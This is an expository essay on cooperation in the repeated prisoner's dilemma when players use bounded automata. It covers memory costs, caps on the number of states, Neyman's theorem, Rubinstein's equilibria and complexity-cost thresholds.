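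Tit-for-tat takes some work even when a player can see the opponent's last move. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games*, a 2026 paper on the physical costs of decision-making, lists three steps that the strategy requires in every round: observing and classifying the opponent's move, retrieving the rule from memory, and selecting the response. Each step uses energy in a living organism or a physical computer. If skipping these steps saved a player even a thousandth of a point, always cooperating would be a better reply to tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself.

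Halpern and Pass also allow costs for randomising or computation, provided that machines as simple as tit-for-tat incur none. This condition is strong because it makes a small amount of computation free and the next small amount costly. It is partly defensible in an experiment where the screen shows the other player's move after every round, since people will probably notice the move whether or not they plan to respond, and ignoring it would save them little effort. But they still have to apply tit-for-tat, and it remains an equilibrium only if the effort of applying it has no cost.

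Muhammad and Joseph (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* that cooperation between two grim triggers breaks down in the same way when every state has a cost. Neither machine ever uses its punishing state, so either player can avoid the cost of that state by switching to a one-state machine that always cooperates.

### If later rounds count in full

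Without discounting (δ = 1), defecting in the last round gains 2 points however long the game is. Halpern and Pass therefore assume that the cost of memory grows without limit as N increases, so that it eventually exceeds this gain. A flat charge of 2 would also be enough in any game of more than two rounds. But a smaller flat charge would not become sufficient in a long enough game, as it does with discounting.

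If the charge does grow, the required length of the game depends heavily on how one measures memory. At 0.1 points for each round a machine has to count, 20 rounds are enough. At 0.1 points for each bit of memory, the charge reaches 2 points only when the counter needs 20 bits, which takes a game of more than 500,000 rounds.

This is a serious problem because δ = 0.9 is hard to justify for a game that people finish in one sitting. Somebody who plays fifty rounds in an hour and collects the money at the end has little reason to value a point in round 50 less than a point in round 1. Their δ is close to 1, so keeping count would have to be about as unpleasant as losing 2 points. In a 2011 summary of their work, Halpern and Pass leave out discounting and assume that players lose more by counting than they would gain by defecting. That is the condition to check against experiments played in one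 sitting.

Discounting is more natural if the game may stop early. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, and always ends after round 50, players reach round 50 less than 1% of the time. A small cost of counting could easily outweigh the benefit of being ready for it.

### If only one player pays for memory

Halpern and Pass also describe an equilibrium for a game in which only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. In ten rounds with δ = 0.9, the tit-for-tat player earns 14.80 and the other earns 18.28, while each would have earned 17.59 if both had used tit-for-tat. Both players still cooperate in the first nine rounds, but the one who is charged for keeping count loses 8 points in the tenth, before discounting.

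The equilibrium needs three further conditions, which they do not state. The player with free memory must use tit-for-tat in the first N−1 rounds, since unconditional cooperation would let the other player defect throughout for free. The charge must also be higher than 2δ^N. The player who pays for memory now faces an opponent who will defect in round N whatever happens, so a defection in round N−1 brings no extra punishment. By counting rounds, that player could defect in both of the last two rounds and gain

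2δ^(N−1) + 2δ^N.

With δ = 0.9, the smallest sufficient charge therefore rises from 0.70 to 1.47 for ten rounds, from 0.085 to 0.18 for thirty, and from 0.010 to 0.022 for fifty. The game must also have at least four rounds, because in a three-round game the machine that cooperates once and then defects would make both gains without using memory.

The charge still falls towards zero as the game gets longer, so the one-sided result still holds after these corrections. Unlike the two-sided result, it predicts that if people differ in how hard they find it to keep count, some pairs will cooperate until the last round, when one player will defect and the other will still cooperate.

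### Other equilibria, and the tie with always cooperating

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since always defecting requires no memory and so incurs no memory cost. Over ten rounds with δ = 0.9, each player then earns −17.59, whereas two tit-for-tat players earn 17.59 each. Muhammad and Joseph find that mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game, whatever the cost of a state. A cost of memory makes cooperation possible, but the model does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. That depends on what they expect of each other.

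If both players cooperate in every round in equilibrium, neither can be using a machine that is charged for memory, because always cooperating would make the same moves without the charge. The only deterministic memoryless machines that cooperate with each other throughout are tit-for-tat and always cooperating. But a player who expects the other to cooperate unconditionally does best by defecting. So tit-for-tat is the only deterministic machine that two players can use to cooperate throughout in equilibrium.

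Randomising machines add more possibilities. Lesigang and colleagues study infinitely repeated additive games without discounting, and characterise all the equilibria in which both players use the same rule and respond only to each other's last move. By their conditions, a rule that starts by cooperating and cooperates whenever the other player just did is in equilibrium with itself if always cooperating does at least as well against it as always defecting. With the standard payoffs, the rule only has to punish a quarter of defections to give the other player no reason to defect.

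In a strict equilibrium, a player who switched to any other machine would do worse. The tit-for-tat equilibrium is not strict, because a player who switches to always cooperating loses nothing. Both machines are free and make the same moves against tit-for-tat. Lesigang and colleagues prove more generally that, in their equilibria, an opponent gets the best payoff available against a rule by using only the moves that the rule uses against itself. A rule that always cooperates with itself therefore gives its opponents no reason to keep a punishment ready.

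The equilibrium depends on both players being ready to punish defection. If one player switches to always cooperating, the other's best reply is to defect throughout, which earns 29.31 in the ten-round example. In that example, always defecting earns more on average than tit-for-tat if the chance that the opponent always cooperates is above about 70%.

In a population, this could happen gradually, as unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players without any disadvantage until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Biologists and game theorists call this an indirect invasion. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) reports that small positive costs of complexity make such invasions a general problem for cooperation in repeated games. None of the more cooperative equilibria withstands them, while a population that always defects can resist any invader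 that starts out rare enough. Even so, the average level of cooperation in the paper's evolutionary dynamics can vary widely, so cooperation can return after it has broken down.

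## Cooperation when the size of strategies is capped

When a player's payoff is reduced for using memory, tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium as soon as its reduction is larger than the one for always cooperating. A cap on size avoids this problem. Each player may choose any automaton with up to a fixed number of states, and using those states doesn't reduce the payoff, so no player gains by giving up the state that punishes defection. The models below also do not discount later rounds.

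### Caps too low for counting

If each player's cap is at least 2 states but less than N, a pair of tit-for-tats is always an equilibrium, according to the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity*, which discuss a 1994 paper by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. For example, when N = 10, players with caps from 2 to 9 states can use tit-for-tat but can't count to the last round.

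With the standard payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. As before, a defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points and loses 8 in the next round, unless it comes in the last round. A player who switches to another machine therefore earns

30 − 6 × (number of defections in rounds 1 to 9) + 2 if the player defects in round 10.

A single early defection limits the total to 26. The only way to earn more than 30 is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32. By the counting argument, this takes ten states, so no machine under the cap can do it. Choosing at random among machines doesn't help, because it earns only the average of their totals.

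Cooperation also requires a cap high enough to let players punish defection, though still too low to let them count the rounds. With a cap of one state, a player can only cooperate in every round or defect in every round. Defecting in every round earns 50 instead of 30 against a cooperator and −30 instead of −50 against a defector, so both players defect.

If only one player has a cap, there is an equilibrium like the one in which only one player pays for memory. The capped player uses tit-for-tat and earns 22 points, while the other defects only in the tenth round and earns 32. The cap must be at least two states and at most eight, since with nine the capped player could defect in the last two rounds.

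These equilibria use simple strategies, but in a ten-round game they require at least one player who can't count to ten. That assumption is more plausible for a game of several thousand rounds with no record of the score. For ordinary experiments, a cap well above N is more relevant.

### Neyman's theorem

Once both caps reach N, two tit-for-tats are no longer in equilibrium, because either player can count the rounds and gain 2 points by defecting in the last one. No other pair of fixed machines can cooperate in equilibrium either, even for one round. A player who faces a fixed machine can work out its moves in advance and play a sequence of N replies using N states, one for each round, so the proof that rules out cooperation in the unrestricted game applies here too.

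Cooperation is therefore possible only if players choose their machines at random, so that neither knows exactly which machine the other is using. Neyman proved in 1985 that this can be enough. In Neyman's later restatement, the theorem covers games of N rounds in which both caps lie between N^(1/k) and N^k, where k is any positive whole number. If N is large enough for the given k, the game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation.

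With the standard payoffs, each player then earns at least 3 − 1/k per round. For k = 3 and a game of 1,000 rounds, the caps could be anywhere from 10 states to a billion, and the average payoff would be at least 2.67. The theorem guarantees this only if 1,000 rounds is long enough for k = 3, and it doesn't specify the minimum length, N₀. A larger k allows a wider range of caps and brings the players closer to full cooperation, but may require a longer game.

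A billion states are far more than a player needs to count to 1,000. The equilibrium works because each player makes the other use its states for something else, leaving too few to count the rounds.

### Using up the other player's memory

Zemel (1989), in *Small talk and cooperation*, added communication to the game, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Here is a version with ten rounds, the standard payoffs and a cap of 102 states for each player. The players can send a message along with every move. Each has a list of 100 possible messages, and the two lists have none in common. Both players follow this script:

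- In round 1, cooperate and send a message chosen at random from your own list.
- In every later round, cooperate and repeat the message that the other player sent in round 1.
- If the other player defects or sends the wrong message, defect for the rest of the game.

A machine that follows the script needs one state for the first round, one for each of the 100 messages it may have to repeat, and one for defecting. This uses all 102 states it is allowed.

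Suppose a player wants to defect in round 10 whenever the other player's message is, say, "apple". The player's machine must repeat "apple" in rounds 2 to 9 while keeping count, which takes eight states instead of one. Because the number of states is capped, the machine can no longer repeat seven of the other messages.

If the other player sends "apple", which has a 1 in 100 chance, the plan gains 2 points. If the other player sends one of the seven messages that the machine cannot repeat, cooperation ends almost immediately. The player's best option is then to defect in round 2, earning 3 and 5 in the first two rounds and −3 in each of the other eight. The total is −16 instead of 30, a loss of 46. On average, the plan gains 0.02 points and loses 3.22.

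A machine that prepares to count for more messages does even worse, because each additional one leaves another seven messages that it can't repeat. Defecting before round 10 also loses more than it gains. Both players therefore do best by following the script, so they cooperate in all ten rounds even though each has ten times as many states as counting requires.

The messages need no meaning, but they must be unpredictable. If a player always sent "apple", the other could prepare for that message alone and would have plenty of states left for counting. The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed.

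### Messages made of moves

In the ordinary game, players can communicate only by cooperating and defecting. An opening sequence of d moves can stand for any of 2^d messages, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 messages and twenty for more than a million. The number of states the other player needs grows very quickly with the length of the opening, while the opening remains a small part of a long game.

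Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used a procedure of this kind in their 1994 paper. They called each player's opening sequence a "business card". *Rationality and Complexity* outlines the steps:

1. Each player chooses a business card at random and plays it in the first d rounds.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards produced.
3. They cooperate for a certain number of rounds.
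4. Each plays a combination of the two cards, to prove that they still remember the other's. They then return to step 3 and continue to the end of the game.

A player who departs from the procedure faces defection from then on.

Step 2 is necessary because some cards would otherwise score higher than others. With the standard payoffs, a player earns 2 points more for every defection on the card, so everybody would choose a card with only defections and have nothing to remember. Players can even out the scores by following their cards with the opposite moves, cooperating where the card had a defection and defecting where it had cooperation. Each player has then cooperated d times and defected d times, and both score 0 whichever cards they chose.

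The combination in step 4 is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two cards. At each position, both players make one move if the cards agree and the other if they differ. Nobody can work out this sequence without knowing both cards. It is also fair to both players, because they make the same moves at the same time.

The players have to repeat step 4 throughout the game. If they used the cards only at the start, a machine would not need to store the other player's card after the opening, and it could count down to the last round with the same chain of states for every card. Because the players keep using the cards, the machine needs a separate set of states for each card the other player might have.

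As a rough example, consider a game of 1,000 rounds with cards of ten moves. After spending 20 rounds on the cards and the evening out, the players could cooperate in ten stretches of 89 rounds, separated by nine repetitions of the combined card. The players earn nothing on average in the card rounds, so each averages 2.67 points per round over the whole game.

A machine needs about 99 states per card to go through one stretch of cooperation and one repetition. It can reuse these states every time, so it needs about 101,000 states for all 1,024 possible cards. To recognise round 1,000, it has to distinguish the tenth stretch from the first nine, which takes about 980 states for a single card. If the cap leaves no room for them, the machine has to drop the states for about nine other cards. The player would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 2 points and a 9 in 1,024 chance of losing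 about 5,000.

This explains why counting is unattractive, but a complete proof must also rule out machines that free up states by skipping a part of the procedure that the other player never tests. For example, a machine could stop checking whether the other player evens out the score correctly and use the saved states for counting.

### How large the caps can be

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the result from caps that are a power of N to all subexponential caps. A cap is subexponential if its logarithm becomes negligible compared with N as the game gets longer. Powers of N qualify, as does 2^√N, which eventually exceeds every power of N, but 2^(N/10) does not. According to Neyman, their theorem required payoffs to be rational numbers and covered outcomes that the players can reach by repeating a single pair of moves, such as constant cooperation.

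Neyman removed these restrictions in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). The paper also shows that only one cap has to be subexponential, as long as both are at least N. The example in which only one player had a cap suggests why. If one player can count to the end and the other can't, the player who counts will defect in the last round, but the other can't respond by defecting in the round before. Cooperation unravels only if both players can keep moving their first defection earlier. In a long game, a single defection in the last round hardly affects the average payoff.

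Hernandez and Urbano (2008), in *Codification schemes and finite automata*, used information theory and coding theory to improve Neyman's bounds. These fields apply because the players are trying to send messages that take few rounds to play but many states to remember.

Cooperation disappears when the caps are large enough for players to use every possible strategy. A machine needs at most one state for each sequence of moves the other player could have made. There is one such sequence before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3, and so on, for a total of 2^N − 1 over N rounds. A cap of this size has no effect, so only constant defection remains in equilibrium. That takes 1,023 states for ten rounds and about 10^30 for a hundred. Neyman's survey gives a more general result, that caps above e^(cN) restore the equilibria of the unrestricted game for some constant c that depends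 on the game. His theorems don't cover caps that grow exponentially but more slowly than this.

Up to that point, the caps allow many outcomes besides cooperation. As the game gets longer, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those that the folk theorem allows in the infinitely repeated game without discounting. In one such equilibrium, one player could average close to 4.5 while the other gets barely more than −3. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the caps. The cap gives the players no reason to choose one of these equilibria over another.

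### Other kinds of limited machine

Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, instead capped the number of states in a Turing machine, which limits the size of the player's program but not its memory. They concluded that players can come close to full cooperation in equilibrium here too, even though such machines can record the whole history of the game and count its rounds.

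To defect in round N, however, the program has to contain the number N in some form. This takes little space, since even a million is only 20 binary digits long. Some numbers, such as large powers of ten, can take less space than their digits would, because a program can calculate them by a short rule. A cap must therefore be very low to make storing N difficult, and how low depends on whether a short rule produces N as well as on its size.

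In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple device from the study of neural networks. The perceptron adds up weighted inputs and chooses its move based on whether the sum passes a threshold. If the limits on the machines are tight enough and the game is long enough, cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium outcome. This remains true when the automaton has more than N states, so again one player's ability to count does not necessarily destroy cooperation.

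### Whether people could play this way

Halpern and Pass object that people do not use such complex strategies, and this is a serious problem for the equilibria with large caps. Halpern adds in his survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* that people clearly do not find best replies by extensive computation. Two people following the business-card procedure would defect in about half of the first 2d rounds, cooperate for a while, and then go back to a mixture of cooperation and defection at fixed intervals, whereas two people using tit-for-tat would cooperate from the first round.

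The objection does not apply to the equilibria with caps below N, which require only tit-for-tat. But in a ten-round game, those equilibria apply only to people who cannot keep track of ten rounds. Neither they nor the equilibria with higher caps describe an ordinary player who can count to ten and has never thought of exchanging coded messages.

One reply is that Neyman meant his theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* to justify cooperation between otherwise fully rational players, not to describe people's strategies. For this purpose, it is enough that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The theorem shows that the usual conclusion, that rational players must always defect, depends on letting them use enormously complex strategies. It leaves open why actual people cooperate.

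Another reply is that people who are playing several games at once, or doing another task while they play, may have too little memory or attention left to count the rounds. Their effective cap for this game would then be below N, and tit-for-tat would be enough. This is a more natural explanation than an opening sequence, but it no longer relies on the theorems about large caps. It also needs evidence that players lose count, which is hard to believe if the round number is on the screen.

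The procedures for large caps also depend on the players knowing each other's caps. In their lecture slides, *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, Yue and Mengrui call Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result "fragile" because a player with a larger automaton can earn more. In the message game above, a player who secretly had seven extra states could prepare to defect after one of the 100 messages at no risk, gaining only 0.02 points on average. With 700 extra states, the player could do this for all 100 messages and gain the full 2 points. Tit-for-tat under small caps avoids this problem because each player needs to know only that the other has fewer than N states.

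### Noise, and a limit on time

Another objection, from Mor and Rosenschein's *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that equilibria that exhaust the machines' states collapse if there is any noise. A single wrong move while a player is sending or repeating a card looks the same as a failure to remember it, and the punishment is permanent. If each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally making the wrong move in each round, a game of 1,000 rounds has about a 14% chance of finishing without an error.

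The players could use longer cards and overlook one wrong move in each repetition. But a player could then defect once in every repetition without being punished, so the benefit of overlooking mistakes would have to outweigh the harm from these defections. Noise also disrupts tit-for-tat, since one accidental defection sets off a series of alternating defections, but the players at least return to cooperation if another accident breaks the series.

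Mor and Rosenschein propose limiting time instead of states. In their game, the players have N clock ticks, and a player who is still computing when a tick ends has to wait. If one player waits and the other moves, both get 0 for that tick. Each comparison takes time. Grim trigger needs only one simple comparison per tick, to check whether the other player cooperated, so two players using it can cooperate in every tick. To defect in the last tick, a player also has to compare a counter with N. Mor and Rosenschein argue that this takes an extra tick, and that an opponent playing grim trigger sees the delay and responds by defecting.

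With ten ticks and the standard payoffs, two grim triggers earn 30 each. A player who pauses in the ninth tick to check the counter has earned 24 by then and gets nothing for that tick. The opponent then defects in the tenth, and the player can do no better than wait again and finish with 24. Counting therefore leaves the player worse off than cooperating throughout.

Their proof does not account for a player who stops checking the other's moves and uses that time to count. Ten is 1010 in binary, the first number with a 1 in both the eights and twos places. A player could check only the eights digit until it becomes 1, in tick 8, and then check only the twos digit, which next becomes 1 in tick 10. This takes one simple comparison per tick, the same as grim trigger, and causes no delay. The proof therefore works only if updating the counter also takes time. That would fit the model's general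 idea that all computation takes time, but the formal rule covers only comparisons.

Grim trigger is also at least as sensitive to noise as the equilibria that Mor and Rosenschein criticise, since one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. They suggest making the game less vulnerable to noise by letting players change partners. After a mistake, a player could then start again with somebody else instead of defecting until the game ends.

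## What happens when every state of a strategy costs something

Under a cap on the number of states, players can keep a punishing state ready at no cost. If each state instead lowers a player's payoff, so does keeping the punishing state ready, and cooperation can break down even in the infinitely repeated game, where the folk theorem would otherwise allow it.

When two grim triggers play each other, neither uses its defecting state, so either player can save a state by switching to always cooperating. The other player can then defect in every round and earn 5 each time instead of 3. Two tit-for-tats fail for the same reason. This holds however small the cost of a state is, because deleting an unused state loses nothing.

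Rubinstein (2021) tells this as a story in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*. Two players begin as unconditional cooperators, until one switches to defection. Both then adopt grim trigger, which works until one of them notices that the punishing state is never used.

### Payoff first, states second

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, each player wants the highest possible average payoff per round. If two machines earn the same average, the player prefers the one with fewer states. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They represent a cost so small that it only breaks ties, so a player would add a million states to raise the average by a hundredth of a point.

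Two finite machines can be in only finitely many combinations of states, so a combination eventually recurs, and from then on play repeats in a cycle. Only the cycle affects the average payoff, because a finite number of opening rounds doesn't change the average over an infinite game.

Rubinstein thinks of the cost as a small fee due in every round. He compares the loss of unused states to the way institutions, organisations and human abilities tend to decay when nobody uses them. He also calls the number of states a "fairly naive" measure of complexity.

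His solution is the semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player can gain at any point during play by replacing their machine, given that the other machine continues from its current state. Nash equilibrium requires this only before round 1. The stricter requirement eliminates any state that a machine uses only in the opening rounds, because the player would discard it as soon as those rounds were over. Every state must therefore recur in the cycle.

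If every state has a cost, permanent mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, as a short proof by Muhammad and Joseph shows. Once both machines have settled into cooperating forever, a player whose machine has more than one state could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and avoid the cost of the other states. Both machines would therefore need to have just one state and always cooperate, but then either player could gain by defecting.

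Rubinstein proved something stronger, that the cycle cannot contain even one round of mutual cooperation. The proof has three steps.

**No machine uses the same state twice in a cycle.** Suppose that Row's machine is in the same state in rounds 20 and 25 of a longer cycle. Column could keep Row's machine going through those five rounds forever by repeating the right moves, or could skip them. Column would repeat the five rounds if their average payoff to Column were higher than the whole cycle's and skip them if it were lower, so in equilibrium the two averages must be equal. But then Column could get the same average payoff with a smaller machine that handles only the shorter cycle.

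**Both players change their moves at the same time.** Suppose Row cooperates in one round and defects in the next, while Column cooperates in both. By the first step, Column has a separate state for each of these rounds. Column could instead use one state for both and leave it when Row defects. Column would then be using Row's change of move to count the rounds, a service Rubinstein describes as "free". This would save Column a state, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium. A cycle therefore contains either only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or only rounds in which one player defects and the other cooperates. These are the two diagonals of the payoff table.

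**A cycle with mutual cooperation cannot deter defection.** Since every state belongs to the cycle, a machine can only respond to a defection by moving to a state in the cycle. Suppose two machines alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each averages 0. If one player defects when both should cooperate, the other machine can either go on to its defecting state, as it would have done anyway, or stay in its cooperating state. A player who always defects averages 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, both more than 0, so neither response punishes defection.

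Longer cycles have the same problem. To deter a defection in a cooperative round, a machine must skip a stretch of the cycle that is better than average for the defector. Dropping any mutual defections from the end of this stretch leaves one that ends in a cooperative round and is still better than average. The machine must also deter defection in that round, so another above-average stretch must follow, and so on. Because the cycle is finite, these stretches eventually return to a round where one of them began. The stretches between the two visits to that round make up a whole number of complete cycles, so they cannot all be above the cycle's average.

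This leaves only constant mutual defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. With the standard payoffs, the two players' averages in such a cycle add up to 0, and each player must exploit the other in more than a fifth of the rounds to average more than −3. If they exploit each other equally often, both average 0, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

Two machines with two states each can take turns cooperating while the other defects. Rubinstein calls the states Give and Take. A machine in Give cooperates and then moves to Take, whatever the other player does. A machine in Take defects until the other player cooperates, and then moves to Give. One machine starts in Give and the other in Take. If a player doesn't cooperate when its turn comes, the other machine stays in Take and keeps defecting. This threat remains even when every state has a cost, because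 both machines already need the Take state to take turns.

### Putting the punishment at the start

Cooperation becomes possible again if players cannot change their machines during play. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied the Nash equilibria of the same game. Some of them lead to permanent cooperation, because the players use their punishing states at the beginning, before anyone has done anything wrong.

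The simplest machine of this kind has two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Defect | Opening | Cooperative |
| Cooperative | Cooperate | Cooperative | Opening |

The machine defects in round 1 and after that cooperates whenever the two players made the same move in the previous round. Two copies therefore both defect in round 1 and cooperate in every later round. The machine makes the same transitions as a well-known strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which starts by cooperating.

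With the standard payoffs, the possible replies to this machine compare as follows.

| Reply | States | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect once, then cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | −5 |

A player who always cooperates never gets past the opening state and earns −5 in every round. One who always defects alternates between 5 and −3. No reply of any size averages more than 3, and every one-state machine averages less, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Neither player can delete the defecting state, because without it the two would never reach cooperation.

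Rubinstein had already used a similar example in 1986 to show the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium. The pair is not semi-perfect, because after round 1 neither player needs the defecting state and either could discard it.

The choice between the Nash and semi-perfect tests depends on what a state represents. If a state is something a player must keep maintaining, such as trained staff or a standing procedure, the player saves by dropping it partway through the game, and the semi-perfect test is appropriate. A person who has learned a two-part rule for an hour-long experiment saves little by forgetting half of it after the first round, so the Nash test is more plausible for that player.

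### What the Nash equilibria have in common

Rubinstein and Abreu found that the equilibrium payoffs of symmetric games with two moves, such as the prisoner's dilemma, all lie on two diagonals. With the standard payoffs, one line runs from −3 each to 3 each. The other connects the two outcomes where one player averages −3 and the other 3. The folk theorem allows an area around these lines, including an outcome in which one player averages nearly 4.5 and the other barely more than −3. That outcome mixes mutual cooperation with one-sided defection, so one player would have to change moves while the other did not. Rubinstein and Abreu call the effect of the cost a "striking discontinuity" because even the smallest cost shrinks the area to the two lines.

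In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) explain why the two machines must be the same size. Once a player knows the other's machine, the best plan depends only on which state that machine is in. The plan can therefore assign one move to each of those states, and a machine can carry it out with no more states than its opponent has. If one machine were larger, its owner could replace it with a smaller one and earn at least as much.

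Equilibria with longer cycles follow the same pattern as the two-state machine. The players open by defecting together for many rounds, then begin the cycle, and any wrong move sends the other machine back to the start of the opening. A machine needs enough states to get through the opening, so a much smaller one cannot profit from the cooperation that follows.

The cost greatly reduces the number of possible outcomes, but it doesn't select the cooperative one, since constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

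### More careful players

When grim trigger collapses, a player deletes the punishing state without considering how the other will respond. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, considers players who look one step ahead. In a "lean equilibrium", the two players' machines are best replies to each other in payoff, and neither player can simplify without giving one of them a reason to deviate.

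Two grim triggers pass this test. The only simpler machine that earns 3 against grim trigger is the one that always cooperates, and switching to it would tempt the other player to defect. Two tit-for-tats pass for the same reason. Chen also proves that all equilibria of the kind Rubinstein and Abreu studied are lean, so the new concept keeps all of their outcomes and adds others.

It is less clear why a player would be so careful. If the two choose their machines simultaneously, neither can see that the other has deleted a state. A player could find out only by defecting, which is risky because the opponent may still be using grim trigger. Restraint makes more sense for players who meet many times and gradually learn what others do.

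Chen also studies a measure of complexity that doesn't count threat states, which are states that a machine never leaves and in which it holds the other player to the lowest possible payoff. By this measure, grim trigger is as simple as always cooperating, so dropping the threat no longer makes the machine simpler. Tit-for-tat still counts as two states because it can leave its defecting state.

### Paying to watch the other player

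Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, made the measure stricter by also taking account of a machine's transitions. Chen describes this as measuring how closely a player has to monitor the opponent. Two machines with the same number of states can differ in this respect, because a state needs only one transition if the next state is the same whatever the opponent does, but two if it depends on the opponent's move.

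When every state costs something, the cooperative equilibrium disappears. If two copies of the opening-defection machine play each other, each is in its opening state only when the other defects, and in its cooperative state only when the other cooperates. Each state therefore has one arrow that the machine never uses. A player who deletes these arrows has a machine that defects once and then cooperates whatever the opponent does. It makes the same moves as before against a copy of the original machine, but an opponent can now defect forever without sending it back to its opening state.

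Taking turns fails as well. In Take, the machine has an arrow for the case where the other player refuses to give, which never happens in equilibrium. Without the arrow, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. A player who always defects then averages 1 against it, instead of the 0 it would get by taking turns.

According to Muhammad and Joseph, Banks and Sundaram found that the only equilibria left are those of the single round, so the players defect in every round. An opening punishment can keep a state in use, but not every possible reaction. When players try to limit their reactions as well as their states, neither has a reason to keep a response to a defection that never happens.

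### Choosing machines at random

Hernández and Solan recovered the whole folk theorem by changing two of Rubinstein and Abreu's assumptions, that memory is free except for breaking ties and that players do not randomise between machines. If each state has a small positive cost but players still choose a single machine, the possible outcomes do not change in the limit as the cost shrinks towards zero. If players may randomise but memory only breaks ties, some new outcomes appear. With both changes, every outcome that the folk theorem allows is again possible in the limit, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to.

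Their construction for the prisoner's dilemma has three phases:

1. **Punishment.** Both players defect for k³ rounds, where k is a large number. Any wrong move that a machine detects later will restart this phase.
2. **Babbling.** They alternate between blocks of mutual cooperation and blocks of mutual defection, each about k rounds long. These rounds give each machine a large stock of states.
3. **Regular play.** They repeat a short cycle that produces the desired payoffs, mostly by reusing states from the babbling phase.

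Some of the reused states have to accept either move from the other player, because each occurs at two different points in the game. An opponent who knew which states these were could defect there without being punished, so each player chooses them at random. To find them, the opponent would need a much larger machine, and the extra states would cost more than the opponent would gain.

This construction works only if the cost of a state is neither too high nor too low. Players switch to small machines that skip the opening if it is too high, and searching for the tolerant states becomes worthwhile if it is too low. The construction would fail in Rubinstein and Abreu's model, where memory only breaks ties, because a search is then worthwhile whenever it raises the average payoff at all.

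In their example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and one-sided defection pays the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. The players repeat a cycle of one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation, and three in which player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 averages 7/6 per round and player 2 averages 19/6. The bounds in the proof require k to be more than 288, so each machine has about 25 million states. This is even less believable as an account of how people play than the equilibria under large caps, but it shows that the two-diagonal result applies to players who pick one machine each, not to complexity costs in general.

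The effect of these costs also depends on the game. Lee and Sabourian (2004), in *Complexity and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Negotiation*, cite work by Bloise on other two-player games in which complexity costs eliminate no payoffs. Their own game adds bargaining. In each period, one player proposes a permanent division of a surplus, and if the other rejects it, they play a one-round game before the next proposal. Without complexity costs, the players may delay agreement or disagree forever. With a positive cost and patient enough players, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient or nearly so, because wasteful delay requires strategies that keep track of the past. Complexity costs help the players here only because they can make binding agreements.

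### How high the cost can be

If the number of states only breaks ties, we cannot tell how large a cost cooperation can withstand. Muhammad and Joseph subtract a fixed amount λ from a player's average payoff for each state in the player's strategy, so a player with n states who averages v points per round gets v − nλ. They prove that every equilibrium at a positive λ is also an equilibrium when the number of states only breaks ties. Compared with tie-breaking, a positive λ can therefore remove equilibria but not add any.

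With the standard payoffs, two opening-defection machines each earn 3 − 2λ. The best one-state reply is always to defect, which earns 1 − λ. The pair is in equilibrium if

3 − 2λ ≥ 1 − λ,

which means that λ is at most 2. At λ = 2, each cooperator is left with −1 point per round after costs, while two players who always defect are left with −5.

Taking turns is more fragile. It earns 0 − 2λ, while always cooperating against the same opponent earns −1 − λ, because that player gets −5 and 3 in alternate rounds but needs only one state. When λ exceeds 1, a player does better to stop taking and always cooperate, so the pair breaks down.

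A longer opening is sometimes better. With m opening defections, a machine has m + 1 states, and mutual cooperation survives as long as

λ ≤ [m(R − P) − (T − R)] / [m(m + 1)].

More opening defections make the punishment harsher, but each needs another state. With the standard payoffs, cooperation survives up to a cost of 2 with one opening defection, 1.67 with two and 1.33 with three, so one is best. If the temptation payoff were 10 instead of 5, one opening defection would not be enough, however low the cost, because a player who always defected would average 3.5. Three opening defections would then be best, and cooperation would survive up to a cost of about 0.92.

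Muhammad and Joseph define four thresholds, each the highest cost at which some kind of outcome is still possible.

| Threshold | What is still possible up to this cost | What they prove | With the standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Every equilibrium payoff that exists when states are free | Exact value | 0 |
| λ₂ | Eventual mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium | Exact value | 2 |
| λ₃ | Anything except mutual defection in a semi-perfect equilibrium | Upper and lower bounds | Between 1 and 3 |
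| λ₄ | Anything except mutual defection in a Nash equilibrium | Upper and lower bounds | Between 2 and 6 |

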